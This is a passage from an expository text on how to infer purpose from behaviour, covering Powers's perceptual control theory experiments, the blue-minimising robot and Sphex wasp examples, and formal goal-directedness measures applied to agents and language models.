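The line also gives very little information about the system. Doubling G to 100 changes the slope only from −0.98 to −0.99. But if G stays at 50 and each unit of output moves q by two units instead of one, the slope becomes −50/101, or about −0.5. The slope depends mostly on how the output affects q, which is a property of the system's surroundings. Powers calls this a "behavioral illusion", because an experimenter can mistake a property of the environment for a property of the organism. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* quotes Powers making the same point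 in 1989, when he wrote that control theory explains why behaviour looks like a simple chain from cause to effect and why that appearance is an illusion.

One of Powers's examples is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When a bug moves across its view, the bird turns its head by almost exactly the same angle. If the bird acts to keep the bug's image in one place on its retina, the laws of optics require the two angles to match, and the muscles and nerves involved could be quite irregular. An observer who didn't consider this purpose might instead credit the bird with a nervous system that converts the bug's position into head movements with great precision.

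Powers also applies the idea to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its food supply at two pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20, it will press 40 times. The rat is only keeping its food supply steady, but an experimenter might conclude that requiring more presses makes rats more eager to work. If somebody drops two free pellets a minute into the dish, the rat should stop pressing. According to Powers, both predictions agree with earlier findings.

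A second disturbance can show whether a system is controlling q or only reacting to d. The next table compares the system above with a device that measures d directly and always produces −0.98d:

| Disturbances acting on q | q with the control system | q with the device that measures d |
|---|---|---|
| d = 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| d = 10, plus a new disturbance of 6 | 0.3 | 6.2 |

The control system opposes the new disturbance without any change to its rule, because it responds to q, whatever has moved it.

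### Powers's tracking experiments

Powers asked practised participants to use a control stick to keep a bar of light level with the centre of a screen. A computer added a smoothly varying random disturbance to the bar's position. Participants could detect this disturbance only by watching the bar. In runs of about a minute, the bar typically strayed by about 2% of the full scale. Powers estimated that the strength of the whole feedback loop, which corresponds to G in the example above, was 30 or more.

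The correlation between the disturbance and the stick's position was normally stronger than 0.99, while the bar's position normally had a correlation below 0.1 with either of them. The disturbance could affect the participants only through the bar, but a researcher using a conventional analysis would have dismissed the bar as irrelevant to the participants' behaviour.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists the lack of a reliable relationship between input and output as a prediction of perceptual control theory. The linear example shows that this prediction depends on noise. Without noise, o is always −50q when r is 0, so q and o are perfectly correlated. If d has a standard deviation of 10, and the output contains enough random noise to give q a standard deviation of about 1.4, the correlation between q and o is zero, while the correlation between d and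 o is still −0.99. Less noise would bring back some of the correlation between q and o, so the lack of one is a common but not necessary sign of good control.

In another experiment, Powers changed the connection between stick and bar so that the same movement of the stick had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as in the middle. The relationship between disturbance and stick changed to match, and the bar still strayed by only about 2%. Most participants noticed nothing different. Someone who had treated the original relationship as a law of human behaviour would have needed a new law, although the participants were still doing the same thing.

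Powers then showed participants four bars at once, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved the first and third bars in one direction and the other two in the opposite direction. Participants picked one bar and held it steady. To identify it, Powers calculated a stability factor for each bar by comparing how much the bar varied with how much it would have varied if the stick and the disturbance had been unrelated. The factor is zero when there is no control and negative when behaviour steadies the variable. It was typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled bar. For the others, it fell between −1 and +1 in short runs and came close to zero in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, while covering the others made no difference.

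Participants could also control relationships between the bars, such as keeping the first level with the fourth while both wandered up and down. Powers counted sixteen fixed positions or patterns that a participant could control with the stick, though only one at a time. Neither the equipment nor the stick's movements determined which one a participant chose. An observer who tested only single bars would have concluded that a participant keeping two of them level wasn't controlling anything.

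Powers presented these experiments as demonstrations and reported typical results instead of group statistics. The experiments show that the test can identify a purpose when the experimenter knows the possible purposes. In ordinary life, the observer first has to think of the right variable.

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) found that people are poor at working out a person's purpose by watching them. They filmed two people moving pens joined by rubber bands, knotted in the middle, on a whiteboard. One person moved freely, and the other had instructions to keep the knot over a dot. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out the instruction. In an online study, 13% of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before got it right. In a third study, only five of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot and four of the 39 told to watch the pen succeeded.

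Some viewers thought the second person was drawing a picture, perhaps of two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the second person was doing the opposite of the first. "Doing the opposite" is a good predictive rule, since the task requires roughly equal and opposite movements. Willett and colleagues were right to count it as a mistake about the person's intention, but the viewers had no chance to test it. If a third person had pulled on the knot, someone who was only mirroring the other pen would not have responded.

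### Telling copying from correcting

The same kind of interference can show whether the matching program copies the person's last mark or corrects its own error, which ordinary play can't. Suppose a fault changes every mark on its way to the screen, so that hearts appear as spades, spades as diamonds and diamonds as hearts. The person plays hearts throughout, and the error-correcting program reads its own mark from the screen:

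| Round | Copying program chooses | Screen shows | Error-correcting program chooses | Screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heart | spade | heart | spade |
| 2 | heart | spade | diamond | heart |
| 3 | heart | spade | diamond | heart |

The error-correcting program misses once and then matches every time. The copying program never matches again, because it doesn't sense whether the marks on the screen agree. By Powers's test, it doesn't control matches.

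### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward a little, sweeps its camera around and measures the colours in the image. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser where the blue appears and then moves on. An onlooker would probably say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects, and might guess it's a surgical robot for destroying cancer cells marked with blue dye.

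Alexander then changes the surroundings so that the program and the supposed goal call for different actions:

| Situation | What a capable blue-minimiser would do | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Blue objects in an ordinary room | Fire at them | Fires at them |
| A grey projector casting a blue hologram | Destroy the projector | Fires at the hologram, with no effect |
| Someone approaching to fit a colour-inverting lens | Try to stop them | Ignores them, unless they are wearing blue |
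| The lens in place, so that yellow looks blue | Remove it, or fire at whatever looks yellow | Fires at yellow objects |

Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The goal of removing blue things belonged to whoever built it. An observer could still claim the robot has this goal by adding exceptions for holograms and lenses, but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adjusting a formula to fit every data point without learning anything that would predict the next one.

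One commenter, arguing from control theory, replied that the robot does have a goal. The commenter said it controls the number of blue objects, with a reference value of zero, and fires to reduce the error. The robot isn't aware of this goal, which differs from its designers' aim of building a good destroyer of blue objects. Failing against objects that lasers can't damage would only show that the robot had met too strong a disturbance. Alexander answered that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects, and that a robot with a real goal would resist anyone who tried to reprogram it. He then accepted that the robot had goals in the commenter's broad sense, but said they depended on context and the robot couldn't reflect on them.

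Powers's test helps separate these claims. If someone adds blue objects to an ordinary room, the robot destroys them, and covering its camera makes it stop. So far, the number of blue objects looks like a controlled variable. But with the lens in place, blue objects can pile up while the robot destroys yellow ones. The amount of blue in the camera image is a better candidate, because the robot reduces it with or without the lens. Another commenter suggested a goal of this kind.

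A thermostat's goal is limited in the same way. If someone holds a candle near it, the sensor stays at the chosen temperature while the rest of the room gets cold. The thermostat still controls a temperature, but only the one at its sensor. By Alexander's stricter standard, thermostats would have no goals either, because they don't protect themselves from candles or new settings. The lens therefore rules out the goal the onlooker first attributed to the robot, but whether the robot has any goal depends on how much flexibility a goal requires.

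Another commenter said that the robot wasn't pursuing a goal because it didn't choose actions for their effects on the future. Wei Dai, also a contributor, imagined replacing it with a robot that does. This one represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour and prefers there to be no blue cells. It behaves exactly like the original. It still fires uselessly at the hologram because its model of the world is too simple to include projectors. So firing at the hologram shows that a robot isn't a capable blue-minimiser, but not whether it lacks the goal or the understanding needed to achieve it.

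### The wasp that checks its burrow

For decades, cognitive scientists told a similar story about a real animal. A female digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the popular version, taken from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of seemingly intelligent behaviour that turns out to be mechanical.

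Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also visited a second colony, where the wasps soon began dragging their crickets straight in. Wooldridge's likely source even mentioned, in the same paragraph as Fabre's result, that the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had seen a wasp break the routine. Later studies also found a wide range of behaviour:

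| Study | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex*, on three days | Broke the routine after between four and seven repetitions |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repetitions before breaking it |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine, five gave up the search and four stopped for other reasons |

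The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps go into the burrow to turn round so that they come out facing their prey. Jane Brockmann thought repositioning the prey each time was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner suggested that the regular presence of parasites might explain repeated inspections. An experimenter who sees the visit as pointless has already assumed something about its function.

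The forty repetitions could even count as evidence of a goal. Each time Fabre moved the cricket away, the wasp put it back at the entrance, as we would expect under Powers's test if she were controlling its position. An observer would see persistence if they took her goal to be keeping the cricket at the entrance, but blind repetition if they took it to be getting the cricket into the burrow.

Twelve of Brockmann's wasps repeated the routine to the end, and when she retested fourteen, four got stuck and five broke out of it. Keijzer doesn't claim that wasps are endlessly flexible, but the results don't support a general claim that they only follow a fixed program. Keijzer suggests the story survived partly because it suited both sides of an argument. Fabre used it to separate insects from human minds, and later writers used it to argue that human minds might be mechanical too.

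### When resistance or failure misleads

Resistance to a disturbance doesn't prove that a system has a goal. Suppose a ball is held by a weak spring, and a push of 10 units moves it 10 units. If we add a second spring with the same resting point that is fifty times as stiff, the same push moves the ball about 0.2 units, and the second spring pushes back with a force of about 9.8. The control example gave the same numbers because the same equations describe both systems. A marble in a bowl resists a push in a similar way.

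An observer who knows about the spring can allow for it when predicting how far the ball will move, and will then find no unexplained resistance. With an unfamiliar system, checking for a sensor is more useful. A participant whose bar is behind cardboard can still move the stick but no longer knows which way to move it. A spring has no separate sensor to cover, so the only way to stop it resisting is to remove or weaken it. A sensor can also be made to give a false reading, as when the candle leaves a room cold.

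A system's response to a steady push can provide another clue. Powers's tracking data suggested that participants kept adjusting the stick as long as any error remained. A system like this can eventually cancel a constant disturbance completely, whereas a spring stays slightly stretched. This test would miss some control systems, such as the simple one in the linear example, which also leaves a small error.

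Failure to resist can be just as misleading. Suppose the system with a gain of 50 can't produce an output larger than 5 in either direction. A disturbance of 4 moves q by only about 0.08, but a disturbance of 10 moves it by 5. An observer who tried only the larger one might conclude that control was weak or absent, so it makes sense to start with small disturbances. A system may also fail to resist because it is temporarily pursuing something else, as when one of Powers's participants let three bars wander in order to hold the fourth.

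The test also doesn't explain why a system controls a variable. An observer can establish that a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without finding out whether its owner wants to be comfortable or to grow orchids. The test identifies a goal, but to find the function, the observer still has to learn about the thermostat's history or the household that uses it.

Even a convincing result covers only the disturbances that somebody has tried. The same is true of any calculation that compares how well an agent and a mere device would explain the results. In the rubber-band task, Willett and colleagues accepted both "over the dot" and "in the middle of the page" as correct answers, because the dot was in the middle of the board and the video fitted both. Somebody would have had to move the dot to find out which result the person was trying to keep.

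## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Disturbing a system can rule out some of its possible goals, but it doesn't show how strongly the results favour the ones that remain. Several researchers have tried to calculate this with a *goal-directedness measure*, a number for how well the hypothesis that a system pursues a goal predicts its behaviour. Most of this work starts from Dennett's intentional stance and measures how much an observer gains by treating the system as an agent.

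### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same system. To describe it as a device, an observer gives a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". To describe it as an agent, the observer gives the function that it optimises and works out which actions would do that. The observer then calculates how probable the actual behaviour would be under each description. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

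P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Here "agent" stands for a weighted average over many possible goals, and "device" for a weighted average over many possible mappings.

Describing a falling stone as an agent works poorly, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the agent description "keep the temperature near the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be an enormous list of numbers, while the agent description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

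Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. In an unfamiliar situation, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle made the same move on all n earlier visits to a situation, that move has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). The agent hypothesis has fewer unknowns, namely which balloon the triangle is heading for and how often it makes mistakes.

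The next table gives odds calculated from the published likelihoods:

| What the triangle does | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
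| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | Agent, if agents can change goals | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

(The published figures for following the walls imply two different odds, and the table gives the smaller.)

The triangle that took 66 steps still looked like an agent because its route was even harder to explain as a set of reactions. When the triangle switched balloons, the result depended on whether the observer allowed agents to change goals. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the device description fit the behaviour much better.

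In the random case, the method gives a 92% chance that the triangle is a device, but the simple hypothesis that every move is equally likely would have been favoured over the device description by about 20 to 1. A high probability for "device" means only that it did better than "agent". Similarly, the observer considered only the four balloons as possible goals, so a triangle that wanted to patrol the walls could not have counted as an agent.

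Allowing every possible goal and every possible device creates another problem. In the most general version of the method, a device can be any computer program, with shorter programs starting out more likely. But an observer can turn any agent into a device by adding a program that does its planning. The agent description can therefore never be favoured by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting a program's running time. This could make nearly everything look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty for agents. Whether an observer judges a system to be an agent will then depend on the size of that penalty.

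### Ten moves to the right

Suppose a robot in an open room makes ten moves to the right, towards a lamp. One hypothesis is that it wants to reach the lamp, moves towards it with probability 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three directions. Another is that it moves at random, with a probability of 0.25 for each direction. The ten moves favour the goal by

(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000 to 1

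Even an observer who had thought random movement a thousand times more likely would now favour the goal by 366 to 1.

But the ten moves would be just as likely if the robot were a device that goes right with probability 0.9, whatever is in the room. Even a thousand more moves to the right would not distinguish this hypothesis from the hypothesis that the robot's goal is to reach the lamp. If the lamp is moved to the robot's left, each move to the left favours the goal by 0.9 to 0.033, or 27 to 1, and three favour it by nearly 20,000 to 1. Each move to the right favours the device by the same 27 to 1.

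The observer might then consider a device that steps towards whichever side is brighter. This hypothesis fits the moves both before and after somebody moves the lamp. Putting a wall across the direct route could distinguish this device from a robot that can plan a detour, but a more elaborate device could take detours too. As with any comparison of rival rules, the odds cover only the hypotheses the observer has considered.

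### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Listing every rival device is hard, so *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal only with random choice. The method starts with a *utility function*, which scores how good each result is. It then predicts how a system with that utility function would behave at every level of competence, from always choosing the worst action to always choosing the best.

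For each level of success, they use the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, the probability of choosing action d is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of d)

The number β represents the system's rationality. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The observer picks the β that predicts the actual behaviour best. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the average of

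ln P(action under the best-fitting model) − ln P(action chosen at random)

added up over all the system's decisions. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Their main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. It can go left or right, and the utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model does the same, with β equal to ln 2. The score is then

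0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that an observer could add a minus sign to the score when a system does worse than chance.

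A high score does not mean that the matching program often succeeds. Suppose the person repeats their last mark with probability r and otherwise chooses equally between the other two. If r is even slightly above 1/3, copying is the best way to match, and the program gets the maximum score for three marks, ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. It gets this score whether it matches in 34% of rounds or in all of them. If r is exactly 1/3, all marks are equally good and the score is zero. If r is below 1/3, copying is the worst choice and the unsigned score is again 1.10 nats.

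MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by any number except zero leaves the score unchanged. A system always scores zero for a result that it can't influence. They also prove that if a system can affect one result only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final one. A mouse that can become full only by eating the cheese scores at least as high for eating it as for being full, so the measure can't show that the mouse values the cheese only as a means to something else.

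If the observer doesn't know the goal, a computer can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid with a cliff along the top edge, beyond which lay the goal. Wind sometimes blew the moving agent an extra square towards the cliff. They tested agents that followed a good route but made some moves at random, and also perfect agents with different numbers of goal squares:

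| Agent | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| Perfect, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Perfect, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Perfect, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Perfect, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

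Scores fell towards zero as behaviour became more random. They also mostly fell as the goal area grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best goal found by a computer search stayed high, because the perfect agents always went to the nearest goal squares and the search could pick out just those squares.

When 10% of the agent's moves were random, another goal scored ten times higher than the reward the agent was following. One likely reason is that the model assigns a lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas these agents were just as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. So the goal that best predicts behaviour need not be the one the designer used. The search can also miss good candidates. With one goal square, it found no goal that scored as high as the actual reward.

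MacDermott and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. Their method needs an environment in which the observer can try different behaviours, so a record of what a system did isn't enough. It may also take too much computation in large environments. The score depends heavily on which results the observer chooses to measure. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless.

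### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use the mouse to criticise this way of measuring goals. First they remove the cheese from the maze. Nothing the mouse does can then affect whether it finds any, so a hungry mouse searching everywhere and a mouse with no interest in cheese both score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so it doesn't show that either mouse lacks the goal.

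MacDermott and colleagues can accept this. They say that their score measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a system may be goal-directed even when this evidence is missing. To learn more about the hungry mouse, an observer has to put it in a maze with cheese.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so an observer can't tell whether it is trying to get there or choosing at random. The mouse's score depends on which result the observer chooses to measure. A mouse that always goes left scores zero for ending up in the black hole but 0.69 for entering it from the left, and both calculations are correct.

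Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely anyone can state the goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. An observer can add another condition to almost any goal without changing how well it fits the record. Offering the mouse a different piece of cheese would help test whether it wants that particular piece, but many other distinctions would remain untested. Similarly, in the grid with four goal squares, the perfect agents' behaviour fitted both "reach any of them" and "reach the nearest ones".

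MacDermott and colleagues' last example has two mice, each choosing where to go while observing the other's choice. Their method needs causes to run in one direction, but here each choice affects the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle some cases like this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of choices.

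An observer can reduce this difficulty by dividing time into small steps, so that each mouse reacts only to what the other has already done. The observer can also treat one mouse's habits as part of the other's environment. This works well enough if those habits stay the same. But if the mice keep adapting to each other, the environment changes during the measurement, and a score from the first hour may be useless in the second.

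Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score describes how well a system fits an observer's chosen framework. They would rather run realistic simulations of several agents and watch what happens than try to identify a goal. They don't object to using the existing measures as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions clear.

Their examples support the narrower conclusion that a score needs a stated goal, a set of possible actions and an environment, much as usefulness needs a stated standard. Once an observer has specified these, two people who do the calculation should get the same number. But they can't leave out the specification and say that the mouse has 0.19 nats of goal-directedness, the way they could say that it weighs 20 grams.

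### Allowing for what a system can do

A system might fail because it isn't pursuing a goal or because it isn't capable of reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a system's performance with the best it could do using the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

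A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. With three to choose from, picking two at random gives an average tower of 15 centimetres, and always picking the tallest two gives 16.25. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16 centimetres but averages 15.75. Its score is its improvement over random picking divided by the improvement it was capable of, which is 0.75/1, or 0.75. If it averaged 16, it would score 1 despite sometimes choosing the wrong blocks.

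Everitt and colleagues assessed what each model could do by testing the necessary skills separately. They recorded the error in a model's estimate when its only task was to measure one block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions or irrelevant text.

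They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including one that recorded whether they rebuilt a tower after it fell.

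Everitt and colleagues also tried telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", or telling it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement worsened them, but even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

A score below 1 doesn't necessarily show weak motivation, because the model may also be pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which its developers may have trained it to do. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. Most importantly, it measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions and can't discover a different one. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

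Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this correction could help with the black hole. But if every choice leads to the same result, the best result equals the random one and the formula divides by zero. The observer then gets no score, which is probably better than a misleading one, but still learns nothing more about the mouse. The correction also doesn't help the observer decide how precisely to state the goal.

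### Opposite goals, opposite planning

Both the maximum-entropy measure and the capability correction make assumptions about how a goal leads to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without them. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

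p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. The matching program has at least these four explanations when it plays someone who usually repeats:

| What the program wants | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| To match | Chooses the action with the best result | Copies |
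| To mismatch | Chooses the action with the worst result | Copies |
| To copy, for its own sake | Chooses the action it likes best at that moment | Copies |
| Nothing | Copies regardless of what it wants | Copies |

McGregor and colleagues showed that an observer can make opposite goals fit the same behaviour by attributing different beliefs to the system. Here the observer can keep the beliefs the same and instead change how rational they assume the program to be.

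Moving the cheese in a maze doesn't by itself show whether a mouse wants it. A mouse that wants the cheese and plans well will follow it, but so will a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst available move. If the observer knew that the mouse always chose the best action, watching it in enough different mazes could reveal its goal. Without knowing how rational the mouse is, the observer might learn nothing about its goal from any number of mazes.

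The explanation that the mouse hates cheese is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one, so we can't reject it for being too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given pair of planner and reward. A programmer can turn a sensible pair into its opposite by adding just two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner.

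The simplest explanations may be even less helpful. A programmer who already has the complete policy can add "it does this whatever it wants" or "it wants to do exactly this" in very little code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of human wants would take much more code, because it would have to describe how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. All their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, because any explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to favour it.

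People nevertheless often agree about what somebody wants and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour. An observer can't learn these just by watching. MacDermott and colleagues assume that an agent usually makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones. Orseau and colleagues assume that it usually chooses the best action but occasionally slips. These assumptions may be good ones for a mouse, but a high score for "wants cheese" depends on them as well as on what the mouse does.

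### Looking inside a language model agent

If an observer could find out what a system believes without relying on its actions, fewer explanations would fit its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model was given a text version of a maze showing every wall, then moved one square at a time towards a goal. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to full of walls.

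The model chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

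They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was much less accurate about walls. The map became harder to recover after the model had reasoned about its next move, but a different probe's accuracy at predicting that move rose from 41.5% before the reasoning to 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by chance.

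The researchers used the reconstructed maps to look again at the model's mistakes. A move that is wrong in the real maze might be right in the maze as the model represents it:

| Size of maze | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the reconstructed map | Wrong moves that were best on the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
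| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, about 58% of the wrong moves made sense on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model often failed because its picture of the maze was inaccurate, not because it had stopped pursuing the goal.

Some of this agreement must be due to chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards a goal in an open space. At every size, the real maze predicted the model's moves at least as well as the reconstructed map did. If the map showed exactly what the model believed, we would expect it to predict better. The researchers suggest that the model's beliefs are imprecise, and that choosing only the most likely goal position loses information. Allowing several possible positions explained more of the moves, but it also gave each move more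 chances to count as correct.

The probes show that information is present in the model, but they don't show that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a different maze, its choices changed only if they did this in every layer at once. They consider the causal link unproven. They also studied only one model on one simple kind of task, and they already knew the goal because they had put it in the instructions.

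Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe given the networks' raw weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. They argue that systems can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that there may be no common sign of it. Their experiment is weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues' approach, which examined activity during a task instead of raw weights. But finding the goal's position represented in the model's activity doesn't show that the model's behaviour is aimed at reaching it, since an animal running from a predator also has to keep track of where the predator is.

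Researchers don't yet have an agreed definition of goal-directedness to measure against. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure them in an AI system. In the meantime, it points to the time horizon, the difficulty of tasks that a system completes about half the time. That measure tracks how well a system performs but doesn't identify what it is trying to do.

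### Whether purpose reduces to prediction

All the behavioural measures treat a goal as a hypothesis and assess it by how well it predicts or explains what a system does. Recognising a purpose may therefore be only a way of predicting, which would make purposive understanding a kind of predictive understanding.

There is a good case for the view that a purpose is a predictive rule without the details. Somebody who says that a mouse wants cheese expects it to turn left when the cheese is on the left and to take a detour if something blocks the way. Without such expectations, it would be hard to say what they meant. An observer who could calculate every move of AlphaGo's network from its millions of numbers wouldn't predict its moves any better by adding that it wants to win. They would only have a much shorter description of its behaviour.

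The main difficulty is that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer starts with perfect knowledge of the agent's policy. The observer can predict what the agent will do in every situation but still can't tell what it wants, so the missing information can't be a prediction about the agent's behaviour.

A defender of the reduction can answer that if two goals never lead to different predictions, there may be no fact about which one the agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who takes Dennett's view should accept something like this, since on that view several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. But this is hard to accept about people. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying hard to win, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail. The defender would have to say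 that wanting to win is just the most convenient description of the player.

A better defence is to predict the behaviour of more than the system itself. Knowing that the matching program's designers wanted matches doesn't help anyone predict its next mark, but it does help predict that they would probably rewrite the program if the scoring changed. The program's purpose might then be a fact about how it and its designers behave together. This covers many cases that the program's behaviour alone leaves open. However, the same question arises about the designers, because somebody could know every rule they follow and predict the rewrite without recognising that they want matches.

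Purposes also provide a standard for failure. Suppose an observer correctly predicts that a mouse will go the wrong way once in every five turns. The turn is wrong because of where the mouse is trying to go, which isn't part of the prediction. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of an AI agent that books the wrong flight, which leads even its operator to ask what it was trying to do. The answer may well help the operator predict the next booking, but the operator needs to know which flight was wanted to call this one wrong.

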